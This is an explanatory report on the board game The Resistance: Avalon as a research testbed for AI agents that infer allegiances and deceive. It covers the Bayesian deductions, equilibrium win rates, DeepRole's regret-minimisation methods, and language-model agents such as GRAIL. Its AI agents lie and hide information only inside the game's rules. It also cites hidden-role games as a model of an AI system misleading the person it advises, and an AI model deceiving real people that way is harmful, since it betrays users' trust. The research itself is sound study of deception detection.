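# The Resistance: Avalon as a test of inference and deception in AI agents

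## The rules, the inference problem and the best possible win rate

*The Resistance: Avalon* is a party game for five to ten people. Most players are on the good side, which tries to complete a series of missions. The rest are on the evil side, know who their teammates are, and try to make the missions fail without getting caught. Don Eskridge designed the game, and Indie Boards and Cards published it in 2012 as an Arthurian version of Eskridge's earlier game *The Resistance*. Game theorists class it with Mafia and Werewolf as a hidden-role game. Unlike those two, Avalon doesn't eliminate players, and each mission has a public result that players can reason from.

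AI researchers use Avalon because it centres on working out who is on whose side. An agent in two-player poker has no teammates, and an agent in most team games knows who its teammates are. In Avalon, a good player has to infer allegiances from the behaviour of people who may be lying, and cooperate with some of them before knowing whom to trust, while evil players try to pass as good. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes similar situations outside games, such as a computer network in which an attacker controls some of the machines, or a person taking advice from an AI system that may be trying to mislead them.

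### How a five-player game runs

Five players each receive a face-down role card, which makes three of them good and two evil. One good player is Merlin and one evil player is the Assassin. The other two good players, called loyal servants, know only their own roles. Before play starts, the evil players learn who their partner is, and Merlin learns who both evil players are.

Up to five missions follow, with teams of 2, 3, 2, 3 and 3 players. For each mission, a leader proposes a team, the players discuss it, and all five vote simultaneously and openly. If a strict majority approves, the team goes on the mission. Otherwise, the next player becomes leader and proposes a team. Each member of an approved team secretly plays a success or fail card. Good players must play success, but evil players may play either card. A single fail card makes the mission fail. The leader shuffles the cards before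 revealing them, so the players learn how many fail cards were played but not who played them.

Evil wins if three missions fail. If three succeed, the Assassin names the player they believe to be Merlin, and evil still wins if the guess is correct.

Versions differ on what happens when players keep rejecting teams. In the published rules, as given in Dized's *The Resistance*, evil wins after five rejections in a row. In *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025), a study of persuasive AI players, the fifth team goes ahead automatically. The difference matters little if the good players vote together, because the three of them are a majority and at least one of any three successive leaders is good.

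Larger or more complex games add roles. Percival is a good player who learns who Merlin is. Morgana is an evil player who appears to Percival as a second Merlin. Mordred is an evil player whom Merlin cannot see.

### Working out who is evil

A five-player game has ten possible pairs of evil players. Either member of a pair may be the Assassin, and any of the three good players may be Merlin, so there are 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 possible role assignments. DeepRole, the agent in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019), starts by assigning equal probability to all 60.

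Some evidence rules out role assignments by logic alone. A mission with one fail card had at least one evil player on it, and a mission with two fail cards had at least two. *CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for identifying roles from game records, calls this a hard constraint, meaning that any role assignment that breaks it is permanently ruled out. Suppose a game has five players, A, B, C, D and E, two of whom are evil, and that the team {A, B} fails the first mission and the team {C, D} fails the third. Each team had at least one evil player, so E must be good, and four evil pairs remain possible: A with C, A with D, B with C, and B with D.

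A successful mission does not rule out any player as evil, because evil players can play success cards too. It does change the probabilities, by an amount that depends on how evil players behave. Suppose the team {A, B} has succeeded on the first mission. E, a loyal servant, knows that the two evil players are among the other four, which gives six possible pairs, all equally likely at the start. Suppose also that an evil player on this mission plays success with probability 0.7, independently of any partner, and that the choice of team gave E no information. Bayes's rule multiplies each pair's starting probability by the chance of a success if that pair were evil, then rescales the results to add up to one.

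| Evil pair | Chance that {A, B} succeeds | E's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.11 |
| A and C | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| A and D | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| B and C | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| B and D | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| C and D | 1.00 | 0.23 |

The chance that A is evil is the sum over the three pairs that contain A: (0.49 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 4.29, or about 0.44. For C it is (0.7 + 0.7 + 1) / 4.29, or about 0.56. Both stood at 0.5 before the mission, so the success changed E's estimates rather little. A single fail card would have changed them more, to about 0.63 for A and 0.37 for C.

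The result depends on how often evil players are assumed to pass missions. If they passed only three missions in ten, the same success would leave A at 0.30 and C at 0.70. If they always passed the first mission, every number in the middle column would be 1 and both players would stay at 0.5. Evil players often cooperate early for this reason, since a saboteur who behaves like everyone else gives the others no evidence to update on. In play, E isn't told the 0.7 pass rate. Any inference from a success, a vote or a proposal therefore depends on a model of how evil players act, and evil players have an incentive to make that model wrong.

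### Merlin's dilemma

Unlike the other good players, Merlin knows which two players are evil and could tell everyone, but the Assassin would then know whom to name as Merlin. Keeping quiet and voting at random would hide Merlin's identity but wouldn't help the good side. Merlin therefore has to steer the other players towards teams with no evil members while appearing only to guess. This requires a second-order belief, a running estimate of what the Assassin believes about who Merlin is.

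*Training an Assassin AI for The Resistance* (Chuchro, 2022) used almost 6,000 five-player games from the online site ProAvalon, in a version that includes Percival and Morgana. When the good side completed three missions, human Assassins named Merlin correctly 44.8% of the time, against 33.3% for a random pick among the three good players. Chuchro trained a simple linear classifier to make the same guess without seeing any conversation. Its input was four numbers per player drawn from proposals and votes, such as how often that player had approved teams with no evil players and rejected teams with at least one. It found Merlin in 45.9% of test games, about as often as human Assassins did with the whole game in front of them. But the humans and the classifier were often right in different games. In one set of 455 games, both were right in 96 and exactly one was right in 221. The humans may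 have been picking up something in the chat.

Merlin also becomes easier to identify the more he uses his knowledge, and he has to use it more openly when good is struggling. In *Avalon*, WhoaWhoa's online archive of games played among friends, the Assassin finds Merlin about a third of the time when good wins the first three missions, and almost half the time when good needs all five.

Even a Merlin who plays perfectly can be assassinated, because the Assassin can always pick a good player at random. A five-player game has three good players, so a random guess is right one time in three, and the good side can win at most 2/3 of games however well it plays. The six-player game has four good players, which raises the limit to 3/4.

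### Reaching the ceiling

*Mechanically Solving Avalon*, a blog post by a developer named Ben, describes a method that guarantees good three successful missions in a five-player game using only slips of paper. Everyone secretly writes a slip. Merlin writes the names of the three good players, the loyal servants write gibberish, and the evil players write whatever they like. Someone shuffles the slips and reads them out. The good side picks its teams from one of the lists until a mission fails, then discards that list and moves to another. Two evil players can plant at most two false lists, so at most two of the five missions can fail. The slips don't help the Assassin identify Merlin, because the true list contains only what evil already knew and nobody can tell who wrote it. The method doesn't work with three evil players, as in a seven-player game, because three false lists can cause three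 missions to fail.

The shuffle lets Merlin speak without being identified, which ordinary talk cannot do. A 2014 thread on a board-game forum, *If players are able to discuss strategy before playing Avalon*, looked for a way to achieve the same effect with every message in public. In the proposed solution, players exchange encryption keys aloud and then address one another in ciphertext that only the recipient can read. Small leaks such as a longer message could still identify Merlin, so players must pad every message to the same length. Several commenters objected that this breaks the spirit of the game, and the scheme's proponent agreed that nobody should play this way, since it was a puzzle about what is possible in principle.

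In *Solving avalon with whispering* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano assumed that any two players can exchange private messages. He worked out by hand the win rate the good side can guarantee in the simplest versions of the game, one with no special roles and one with only Merlin. Carminati and colleagues later replaced his hand analysis with a general theory and an algorithm, and their values match his wherever the two overlap.

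Their central notion is the hidden-role equilibrium. It is the best strategy the good side can adopt when the evil side knows that strategy and makes the best joint reply to it. In symbols, the equilibrium value is

max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ],

where x stands for the strategies of the good players, y for those of the evil players, and u for the probability that good wins. The good side also sets how long the players talk and how rich their messages may be, and the value is the limit as both grow.

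In Avalon, unlike in two-player games such as poker, it matters which side commits to its strategy first. If evil committed first, the good side could then choose a long random phrase and have every good player say it simultaneously in the opening round. Evil players would have settled their strategy before the phrase existed, so they could not join in, and their silence would reveal them. The analysis therefore has to assume that good commits first. This is also realistic, because a group that agrees on a plan before the deal does so in front of the people who are about to become evil.

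That leaves an enormous space of possible conversations to search. Carminati and colleagues narrow it by imagining a mediator, an extra participant whom everyone knows to be good. The good players privately tell the mediator everything they know. The mediator then recommends a move to every player, including the evil ones, and the good players obey. Evil players may lie to the mediator, but only with reports that a good player could also have made, since any other report would expose them. The researchers prove that no other form of conversation would serve the good side better, a kind of result economists call a revelation principle. The problem is then a game between the mediator and a single adversary who plays for the whole evil side. Standard algorithms can solve two-player games of this kind.

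The second step replaces the mediator with secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic protocols that let a group compute a result from everyone's secret inputs while each member learns only their own share of the output. These protocols withstand cheating as long as more than half of the participants are honest, and in Avalon the good side is always the majority. The players can therefore simulate the mediator themselves, splitting its memory into pieces that no minority can read. Ben's shuffled slips are a crude version of this.

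### The exact values

After further simplifications, which shrink the game from roughly 10⁵⁶ nodes to about 10⁸ or fewer, Carminati and colleagues computed these win rates for the good side:

| Special roles in play | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/10 = 0.300 | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 |
| Merlin | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 3/4 = 0.750 |
| Merlin and Mordred | ≈ 0.410 | ≈ 0.525 |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 5/18 ≈ 0.278 | ≈ 0.291 |
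| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | ≈ 0.558 | too large to solve |

The 3/10 has a simple reading. Carminati and colleagues prove that in the five-player game evil loses nothing by letting both two-person missions succeed, which puts the early cooperation of the worked example on a firm footing. Good then needs one more success from three missions of three players each. There are ten possible good trios, evil can sink every wrong one, and the good side gets three tries. (Christiano's analysis relied on a similar shortcut, which turns out to shift the value slightly in six-player games with Mordred.)

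With Merlin alone, the good side always completes three missions and loses only when the Assassin's one-in-three guess is right, so it can reach the maximum win rate of two-thirds. Adding Mordred lowers the win rate for two reasons. Merlin can identify only one evil player, so good completes three missions in 67% of games. The Assassin can also learn more from the completed missions about who was guiding them, and finds Merlin 39% of the time.

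A Merlin facing two Mordreds doesn't know who is evil, but can still help the good side. If the good side ignored Merlin, it would win 3/10 × 2/3, or 20% of games. It can do better by asking Merlin to come forward privately. Evil's best play is to make no false claim, so the mediator can build every team around one player known to be good. Only six possible good trios include that player, so three tries find the right one half the time. But a player who appears on team after team begins to look like Merlin. If the first trio is right, the Assassin still has three candidates; if the second or third is right, only two. Even with this added risk of exposing Merlin, the good side wins (1/6 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/18, or about 28% of games.

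All these values assume private channels. Carminati and colleagues leave open the best win rate for players who can speak only in public and whose opponents could break any cipher. They show that finding the best strategy under public talk is computationally hard in general, and they do not know whether a finite procedure for it exists. They consider the question particularly important because people at a table talk in public and cannot reasonably run cryptographic protocols.

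Two later papers make progress on related games, but neither solves Avalon. Brand (2026), in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, proves an optimal strategy for Mafia with one mafioso and one detective, where every message from the uninformed side goes to all players. The proof still relies on encryption to create private channels within the public one, so it leaves the open question unanswered. *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026), on the television game *The Traitors*, needs no cryptography. The uninformed players agree that each will vote for the person on their left, so any traitor who votes otherwise is exposed. Real people could follow this rule, but *The Traitors* has no missions and no Merlin to protect.

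### How people do

The cleanest comparison comes from games among five humans that Serrino and colleagues recorded on ProAvalon, where they also tested DeepRole. The good side won 40.3% of these games, far below the 66.7% it could in theory guarantee.

WhoaWhoa's archive is much larger and more varied, with groups of five to ten players using whatever roles they chose. Evil won 6,835 of 12,228 games, or 56%. The archive has since grown, and Xu and colleagues count 12,699 games. In games without Merlin, the two sides won about equally often. In games with Merlin, good completed three missions 68% of the time, but the Assassin then identified Merlin often enough for evil to win 57% of games overall. In five-player games the Assassin guessed correctly 40% of the time, close to Chuchro's figure and to the 41% that *InMind* (2025) reports from just 22 games. Good's win rate was about five percentage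 points higher in games with Percival, and three to four points lower in games with Mordred or Morgana.

In the table of exact values, Merlin more than doubles the good side's win rate with five players, from 0.30 to 0.67, but among the people in the archive, good did somewhat worse with Merlin than without. Part of the reason is that an equilibrium value is the win rate a side can guarantee against flawless opponents. Human saboteurs make mistakes, so ordinary good players can win half of their plain games even though the guarantee is only about three in ten. Merlin's theoretical value also depends on a channel that hides who is speaking, which people at a table don't have. The archive doesn't show how much each factor contributes, because its groups chose their own roles and many of the games with Merlin also included Mordred or Morgana.

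### Choosing the roles for an experiment

The choice of role cards therefore affects what an Avalon experiment tests in AI agents. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), a study of language model agents, mostly uses the five-player set with Merlin and the Assassin. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) leaves both out to concentrate on detecting deception. Without Merlin, good players have nothing to conceal and can say everything they know, so only the evil side has to mislead. When Merlin is included, that player must also manage what others believe, and the loyal servants can help by drawing the Assassin's suspicion onto themselves.

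The benchmark for the good team also depends on whether the game includes Merlin. Winning half of its five-player games would put the team 20 percentage points above the guaranteed value of the plain game, but almost 17 points below the guaranteed value with Merlin.

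## DeepRole: inferring allegiance from actions alone

DeepRole plays five-player Avalon with the Merlin and Assassin roles. It infers who is evil from proposals, votes and mission results, and neither reads nor writes chat messages. Serrino and colleagues at MIT and Harvard presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019. MIT CSAIL's announcement, *Bot beats humans in hidden-identity games*, describes it as the first bot that can win online games in which players don't know at the start who is on their side.

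### Why poker methods did not carry over

DeepRole builds on DeepStack, a 2017 program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. DeepStack searches a few moves ahead, then uses a neural network to estimate the value of each player's position where the search stops. It never has to work out whom to help, and every action after the deal is public. In Avalon, mission cards are played secretly, so an evil player on a team gains private information during the game by knowing which card they played.

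Avalon is also far larger. Game theorists measure the size of such games in information sets, which are groups of situations that a player cannot tell apart when it is time to act. For a loyal servant at the start of the game, all 24 deals that give them that card form one information set. Serrino and colleagues estimated the total from the longest possible game, which has five proposals for each of five missions. Each proposal names one of ten teams, and 16 of the 32 possible vote patterns keep the game going to its full length. That makes (10 × 16)²⁵ sequences, which they round to 10⁵⁶. The product is closer to 10⁵⁵, but it leaves out shorter games and players' private information, so the true number is higher than either figure. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions, and two-player limit poker has about 10¹⁴ information sets.

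Poker programs handle the game's size partly by grouping similar actions, such as bets of 104 and 105 chips. This doesn't work in Avalon, where actions such as approving and rejecting a team are too different to group.

### Learning from regret

The planning half of DeepRole is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). The algorithm works in rounds. In each one it goes through the game tree and compares, at every information set, what each action would have earned with what the current strategy earned. It keeps a running total for each action:

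R(I, a) = max{ 0, sum over rounds of [ v(I, a) − v(I) ] }

Here v(I) is the player's expected payoff at information set I under the current strategies, weighted by the chance that the deal and the other players' choices lead there. The term v(I, a) is the same quantity if the player always takes action a there. R is the regret for not having played action a more often. In the next round, CFR plays each action in proportion to its regret. If an evil player on the first mission has a regret of 3 for playing success and 1 for playing fail, the next strategy plays success three times in four. The final strategy is an average over rounds, with later rounds counting for more.

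Poker versions of CFR run on a tree of public actions, while DeepRole's tree branches on what an onlooker would see, including the number of fail cards but not who played them. For each possible role assignment, the program then deduces who played which card. If a mission fails and only one of its members is evil under that assignment, that player must have played fail. This works for most missions, but not when both evil players are on the team and one fail card turns up, because either could have played it.

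In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, CFR's average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This convergence isn't guaranteed with more than two players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) notes that CFR came close to an equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker but not in Leduc hold'em, both simplified forms of poker. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) and *Easy as ABCs* (2024) explain that CFR in general guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which, over all the rounds together, no player would have done better by sticking to one fixed strategy while the others played as they did. MIT CSAIL wrote that CFR arrives at a strategy that "at worst, ties against any opponent", which is true on average in two-player poker but not in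 Avalon. CFR had still produced strong programs for poker with more than two players, so Serrino and colleagues tested whether it would also work in Avalon.

### From actions to beliefs

DeepRole keeps a probability for each of the 60 role assignments and updates it with this formula:

b(ρ | h) ∝ b(ρ) × [ρ is consistent with h] × π₁ × π₂ × π₃ × π₄ × π₅

Here, ρ is a role assignment and h is the public history of the game. The starting belief b(ρ) is 1/60 for every assignment. The bracket equals 1 if the assignment could have produced the history and 0 otherwise. Each π is the probability that one player, given their role in ρ, would have acted as the history requires. The program rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

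The bracket is there because DeepRole calculates each π separately. Suppose players A and B go on the first mission and one fail card turns up. If an assignment makes both players good, the program assumes that each played success, as good players always do, and gives each a probability of 1. The product is also 1, even though two good players cannot fail a mission. Suppose also that evil players pass a mission with probability 0.7, as in the earlier example, and that nothing else distinguishes the players yet.

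| Evil pair | Product of probabilities | Belief without the bracket | Belief with the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Each of the six pairs with one of A and B | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Each of the three pairs with neither | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0 |

Without the bracket, the three impossible pairs would together hold 57% of the belief, and A and B would look more trustworthy after the failed mission than before it.

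The probabilities π come from the strategies that CFR has just computed for all five seats, so nobody has to supply a figure like 0.7. However, DeepRole interprets other players' actions as if they played the way it would, so a human who sabotages in an unusual way can mislead it.

Because the belief uses only public information, it also reflects how DeepRole's play looks to the other players, which gives the bot a simple second-order belief. Jack Serrino gave MIT CSAIL the example of a two-player mission that fails with the bot on it. The other players then know that one of the pair is evil, so the bot probably won't propose the same team again.

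### The value networks

Even with these methods, CFR cannot search the whole game. DeepRole searches only as far as the next proposal and then relies on a neural network. It has 45 networks, one for each of the five proposals at each of the nine undecided scores (zero to two successes and zero to two failures).

Each network takes in the proposer's identity and the 60 belief probabilities, and passes them through two layers of 80 units. For each of the 60 role assignments, the next layer outputs the probability that good will win if that assignment is the true one. Fixed arithmetic then turns these probabilities into the values CFR needs. In an illustration by Serrino and colleagues, the belief gives probability 0.15 to one assignment in which player 1 is Merlin and players 4 and 5 are evil, and the network predicts that good would win 96% of the time under it. If a win scores 1 and a loss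 scores −1, that assignment has a value of 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92 for player 1. Multiplied by 0.15, it contributes about 0.14 to the value of being a Merlin who sees players 4 and 5 as evil.

The win-probability layer builds in the fact that every game ends in a win for one side and a loss for the other, which a standard network would have to learn from examples. When the researchers replaced this layer with the kind of output layer DeepStack uses, the network made larger errors on situations it had not seen and needed more training data.

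Training starts at the end of the game and works backwards. When two missions have succeeded, two have failed and only the fifth proposal is left, rejecting it gives evil the win. Approving it leads to the deciding mission, after which only the Assassin's guess can remain. CFR can solve these situations without a network. Its solutions train a network for that stage, and CFR then uses that network's estimates instead of searching further when it solves the fourth proposal. This process repeats back to the start of the game.

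For each network, the researchers generated 120,000 game situations. They chose past failed missions at random, listed the pairs of evil players that could have caused the failures, and assigned random probabilities to those pairs and to each player being Merlin. They then ran CFR for 1,500 iterations on each situation. The whole process took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores and one graphics processor, and used no human games.

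### Tests against other programs

Serrino and colleagues built five opponents. One played at random. LogicBot, a set of handwritten rules, kept a list of the role assignments that were still possible. When good, it picked one of these assignments at random and proposed or approved teams accordingly. When evil, it proposed teams and guessed Merlin at random. A third program used CFR, trained for six million rounds on a simplified version of Avalon. This version distinguished situations only by a player's starting knowledge and a few counts, such as how many failed missions each player had been on. The remaining two used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many possible continuations. Both played out 10,000 continuations per move.

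The researchers filled four of the five seats with a mixture of DeepRole and one other agent, then compared how DeepRole and that agent did in the fifth seat. They simulated more than 20,000 games for each mixture. DeepRole did better in most cases, and in every case where at least two of the other four players were also DeepRole.

They also modelled a population of players who gradually switch to whichever program is winning more. When players could choose between DeepRole, LogicBot and the simplified CFR program, a population using only DeepRole was stable. More starting mixtures led to that outcome than to any other, though some led elsewhere. The tree-search programs were too slow for the three-way contest, but in one-on-one comparisons DeepRole was the only stable choice.

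The same method was used to compare DeepRole with weakened versions of itself. Removing the win-probability layer made it weaker, and removing the consistency check as well made it weaker still. No version lacked only the check, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. More computation per move also helped, as versions that ran 100 rounds of CFR prevailed from more starting mixtures than those that ran 30 or 10.

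These results show that the design choices helped, but the opponents were weak and made for an easier test than people do. An evil LogicBot, for instance, guesses Merlin no better than chance.

### Games with people

People on ProAvalon played 2,189 games in groups that included at least one DeepRole bot. They could chat freely among themselves and knew which players were bots. Serrino and colleagues compare win rates for groups with exactly one human or exactly one bot with those for all-human and all-bot groups.

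| Other four players | Fifth player | Overall | When good | When evil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | DeepRole | 46.9% | 34.4% | 65.6% |
| DeepRole | Human | 38.8% | 25.6% | 57.8% |
| Humans | DeepRole | 60.0% | 51.4% | 67.4% |
| Humans | Human | 48.1% | 40.3% | 59.7% |

The sample sizes differ greatly. A lone human joined four bots in 1,451 games, while a lone bot joined four humans in only 80. The other two rows count each game five times, once per seat, so the 1,675 results for all-human groups come from 335 games and the 7,500 for all-DeepRole groups come from 1,500 games.

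When the other four players were DeepRole bots, a fifth bot did better than a human. The gap is over three standard errors on each side, too large to put down to chance. But the human was at a disadvantage because the four bots ignored everything the human wrote and interpreted the human's moves as if another DeepRole had made them, while the fifth bot was playing with the same partners it had trained with. The comparison shows that DeepRole is a better fifth member of a DeepRole group, but not that it plays Avalon better than people do.

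The games with four humans are the better test of that, and there DeepRole's lead is less secure. The raw gap of 11.9 percentage points is about 2.1 standard errors. But DeepRole was evil in 43 of its 80 games, or 54%, while in all-human games 40% of seats are evil by rule. Evil wins more often, so the deal flattered DeepRole. (A fair deal would make it evil in about 32 games out of 80, and would reach 43 or more only about one time in a hundred.) Giving its results the same mix of roles as the humans' lowers its win rate:

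0.6 × 51.4% + 0.4 × 67.4% ≈ 57.8%

The gap shrinks to 9.7 points, or about 1.7 standard errors. DeepRole did better on both sides, by 11.1 points when good (about 1.3 standard errors) and 7.7 points when evil (about one), but each side alone gives weaker evidence than the two combined. DeepRole may well have been the better player, but 80 games are too few to rule out that it was only as good as the average human in the pool. At the same win rates, the gap would have passed two standard errors after about 110 games. Serrino told MIT CSAIL that "Bots are better partners", which is more than these games establish. The researchers also had no measure of how skilled the ProAvalon players were.

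Even so, the bot played competitively with four others who could talk and listen, though it could do neither. Kleiman-Weiner, who led the work with Serrino, told MIT CSAIL that one might have expected the game to require complicated communication.

The belief probabilities show DeepRole's inference more directly. When it was good and played with four humans, its belief in the true evil pair rose quickly in games where three missions succeeded. In games where three missions failed, it had often not identified the right pair. The researchers also fed it records of all-human games from a good player's seat, and its belief in the true pair again grew as the game went on. DeepRole could therefore infer allegiance from human play, which it had never trained on. However, dividing the games by result makes its inference look better in the successful games, because good is more likely to win when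 evil players are easy to spot.

Good won only 34.4% of the all-DeepRole games, compared with 40.3% of all-human games and the two-thirds that good can guarantee with private messages. Silent bots can't send private messages, so they could not be expected to reach that level. Carminati and colleagues also point out that agents of this kind have no theoretical guarantee. The 34.4% therefore measures only DeepRole's play, and a different silent strategy might do better or worse.

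### Two annotated games

Some ProAvalon players posted videos of their games against the bots, and Serrino and colleagues describe two of them. In the first, the human was a loyal servant. After two failed missions and then a successful one, the human had worked out who was evil. But the good bots, including Merlin, kept rejecting teams that the human knew had no evil players. The teams were eventually approved, and the good side won. Serrino and colleagues interpret the rejections as Merlin pretending not to know who was evil.

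West and Fendt (2025) interpret this delay less generously in *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance*. They found that DeepRole also delays when it is a loyal servant with nothing to hide, and even when the evil players are obvious to everyone, for example once the fourth mission has succeeded. A sensible Assassin would learn nothing from the delay. It can also lose good the game, because good bots sometimes reject the fifth proposal, and evil then wins immediately. One likely cause is that DeepRole's training rewards only winning. If its copies usually approve the right team by the fifth proposal, rejecting that team earlier barely lowers its chance of winning. West and Fendt also found that evil bots reveal themselves by approving teams that no good player would accept.

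In the second video, the human played Merlin and repeatedly proposed teams with no evil players. The missions succeeded, but the DeepRole Assassin then correctly identified the human as Merlin. DeepRole's belief formula should raise the probability that a player is Merlin after such accurate proposals, since Merlin is much more likely to make them than a loyal servant. However, one correct guess proves little, because a random guess would be right a third of the time.

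### Giving DeepRole a voice

West and Fendt, at Baylor University, built a program called Avalocution that lets DeepRole speak. It takes DeepRole's public belief, removes every role assignment in which the speaker is evil, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It then chooses from about 100 sentence templates, which can produce more than 1,000 remarks with names filled in.

Each template has a minimum level of confidence. A bot must be 90% sure that a team is free of evil players to say "this pick has no spies", but only 30% sure to say "wow, interesting pick". The program favours remarks that closely match the speaker's confidence and differ from what it has said before. It also drops any remark the speaker is completely certain of, which mostly removes those that a failed mission has already made obvious.

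All the bots talk as if they were loyal servants. An evil bot therefore conceals its role without planning any particular lie, and a Merlin bot's remarks don't reveal what it knows. This helps Merlin stay hidden, but it also means that Merlin can only use proposals and votes to pass on knowledge that could help good win.

Thirty undergraduates each played three games against these bots, as a loyal servant, the Assassin and Merlin, and then filled in a survey. In the survey, 87% agreed that a human could have produced the bots' remarks, 77% said the same of their proposals and votes, and 73% said the remarks had influenced their own play. No comparison group played against silent bots, so the study cannot show whether speech helped DeepRole win. Most of the students were beginners. Only one had played more than 25 games of Avalon, and some approved teams that were certain to include an evil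 player.

Avalocution generates dialogue but does not process what humans type, so their messages do not change DeepRole's belief. Several students found the game more like a logic puzzle than a social game, and 63% asked for bots that could understand what they said and reply.

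## Language models that infer allegiance from conversation

DeepRole ignores what the other players say. Language models can read the conversation, and since 2023 researchers have used them as Avalon agents that discuss and vote. It is hard to combine remarks, which may hint that someone is lying, with votes and mission results, which support firmer conclusions. Early language model agents were poor at drawing those conclusions.

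### The first attempts

In *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT won 22.2% of its games when it played on the good side against evil bots that followed handwritten rules. A rule-following bot playing in its place won 38.2%.

In the same year, Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues released Avalon-NLU, the records of 20 six-person games, including the chat. They asked language models to identify the players' roles from the conversation, and the models of the time did worse than people. Researchers still use the records as a test set.

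Wang, Liu and colleagues tried to improve the agent's play through prompting alone, using a method called ReCon, short for "recursive contemplation". The agent first worked out each player's likely allegiance and drafted a reply. It then considered how the other players would take the draft and revised it. This second pass, which amounts to forming a second-order belief, raised the agent's win rate.

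Newer models have beaten all three results. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) reports that four good players running ReCon on GPT-4.1 won 43% of their games, while four running DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, won 71% without ReCon's two passes. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had current models play many games of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. He saw good players pool their information and break up hidden evil teams, but still found their long-range strategy limited.

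### GRAIL: a graph for the beliefs, a language model for the talk

Small reasoning models can still fail at simple deductions. In a 2025 paper presented at ACL 2026, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues gave the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 the puzzle with two failed teams from the start of this report. Neither model deduced that the fifth player must be good. The researchers' agent, GRAIL, therefore uses a separate probabilistic model for the deduction.

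GRAIL plays six-player Avalon with four good players, two evil players and no special roles, and it is always on the good side. It represents its beliefs as a factor graph, a network that links unknown quantities (here, each player's allegiance) to the rules and evidence that bear on them. One factor is a hard constraint that exactly two players are evil. The others score each player separately, using a small neural network that estimates the probability that a player is evil from the teams, votes and mission results so far. The researchers trained this neural network on more than 100,000 games, without chat, from WhoaWhoa's archive and ProAvalon, although they found that 2,500 to 5,000 would have been enough. Unlike DeepRole, GRAIL therefore learned from human play.

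An algorithm called max-product belief propagation then combines the scores. For each player, it compares the most likely role assignment in which that player is evil with the most likely one in which that player is good. To set the prior for this calculation, the language model takes the chat and the current belief about a player and outputs only "higher", "lower" or "same". GRAIL converts these to probabilities of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β and 0.5, where β is close to zero early in the game and grows later. The researchers used these labels instead of numbers because language models often handle numbers badly.

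Suppose the network's scores for the five other players are those in the second column below. The best assignment in which C is evil pairs C with A, and its score is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.067. The best assignment in which C is good has A and B as the evil players, and its score is 0.101. The belief that C is evil is therefore 0.067 / (0.067 + 0.101) = 0.40. Now suppose C says something suspicious, the language model outputs "higher", and β is 0.15.

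| Player | Network's score | Belief before the remark | Belief after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

Because only two players can be evil, suspicion of C also makes everyone else seem more likely to be good. GRAIL proposes or approves a team only if every member is more likely good than evil, so this one remark would lead it to exclude C from its teams and allow B. The language model also writes GRAIL's messages, using the beliefs from the graph.

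### How GRAIL did against simulated opponents

Rahimirad and colleagues ran 20 games for each pairing of a good team with an evil team. GRAIL and ReCon both used GPT-4.1. The last column leaves out the evil team that played at random.

| Good team | Random evil | ReCon evil | DeepSeek-R1 evil | o4-mini evil | Average of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 68% |
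| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% | 65% |
| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 27% |

GRAIL won 60 of its 80 games overall (75%) and DeepSeek-R1 won 57, which is no real difference. GRAIL's clearer advantage is that it produced less than a tenth as much text as any of the others. Both win rates also depend on weak opposition. Any good team would win at most one game in three against flawless evil players, so the rest of GRAIL's wins came from evil players' mistakes.

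The researchers then removed parts of GRAIL to see which mattered. Without the language model's nudges, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model writing the messages, the graph alone won 75% of 40 games. The complete system won more often, but most of its strength against simulated opponents evidently came from votes and missions. Without the graph, results depended heavily on the size of the language model.

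A larger model didn't always help agents without a graph, either. Players on the good side won less often with the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama than with the 70-billion one. In the chat logs, the larger model tended to agree when evil players asked to be on the team, which may explain the difference.

### GRAIL against people

In the human study, two people played evil against a third person and three AI agents. Each group of three people played twice, once with GRAIL agents and once with agents running OpenAI's o4-mini. None of the people knew they were playing with AI agents. The good side won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL (67%) and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (27%). The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054).

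Rahimirad and colleagues describe GRAIL as the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study. The people were novices, and with only 15 games, the 95% interval for GRAIL's win rate runs from about 42% to 85%. No games had four people on the good side, so the study can't show whether GRAIL was a better teammate than another person would have been. In WhoaWhoa's archive, the good side won about half of its games without Merlin.

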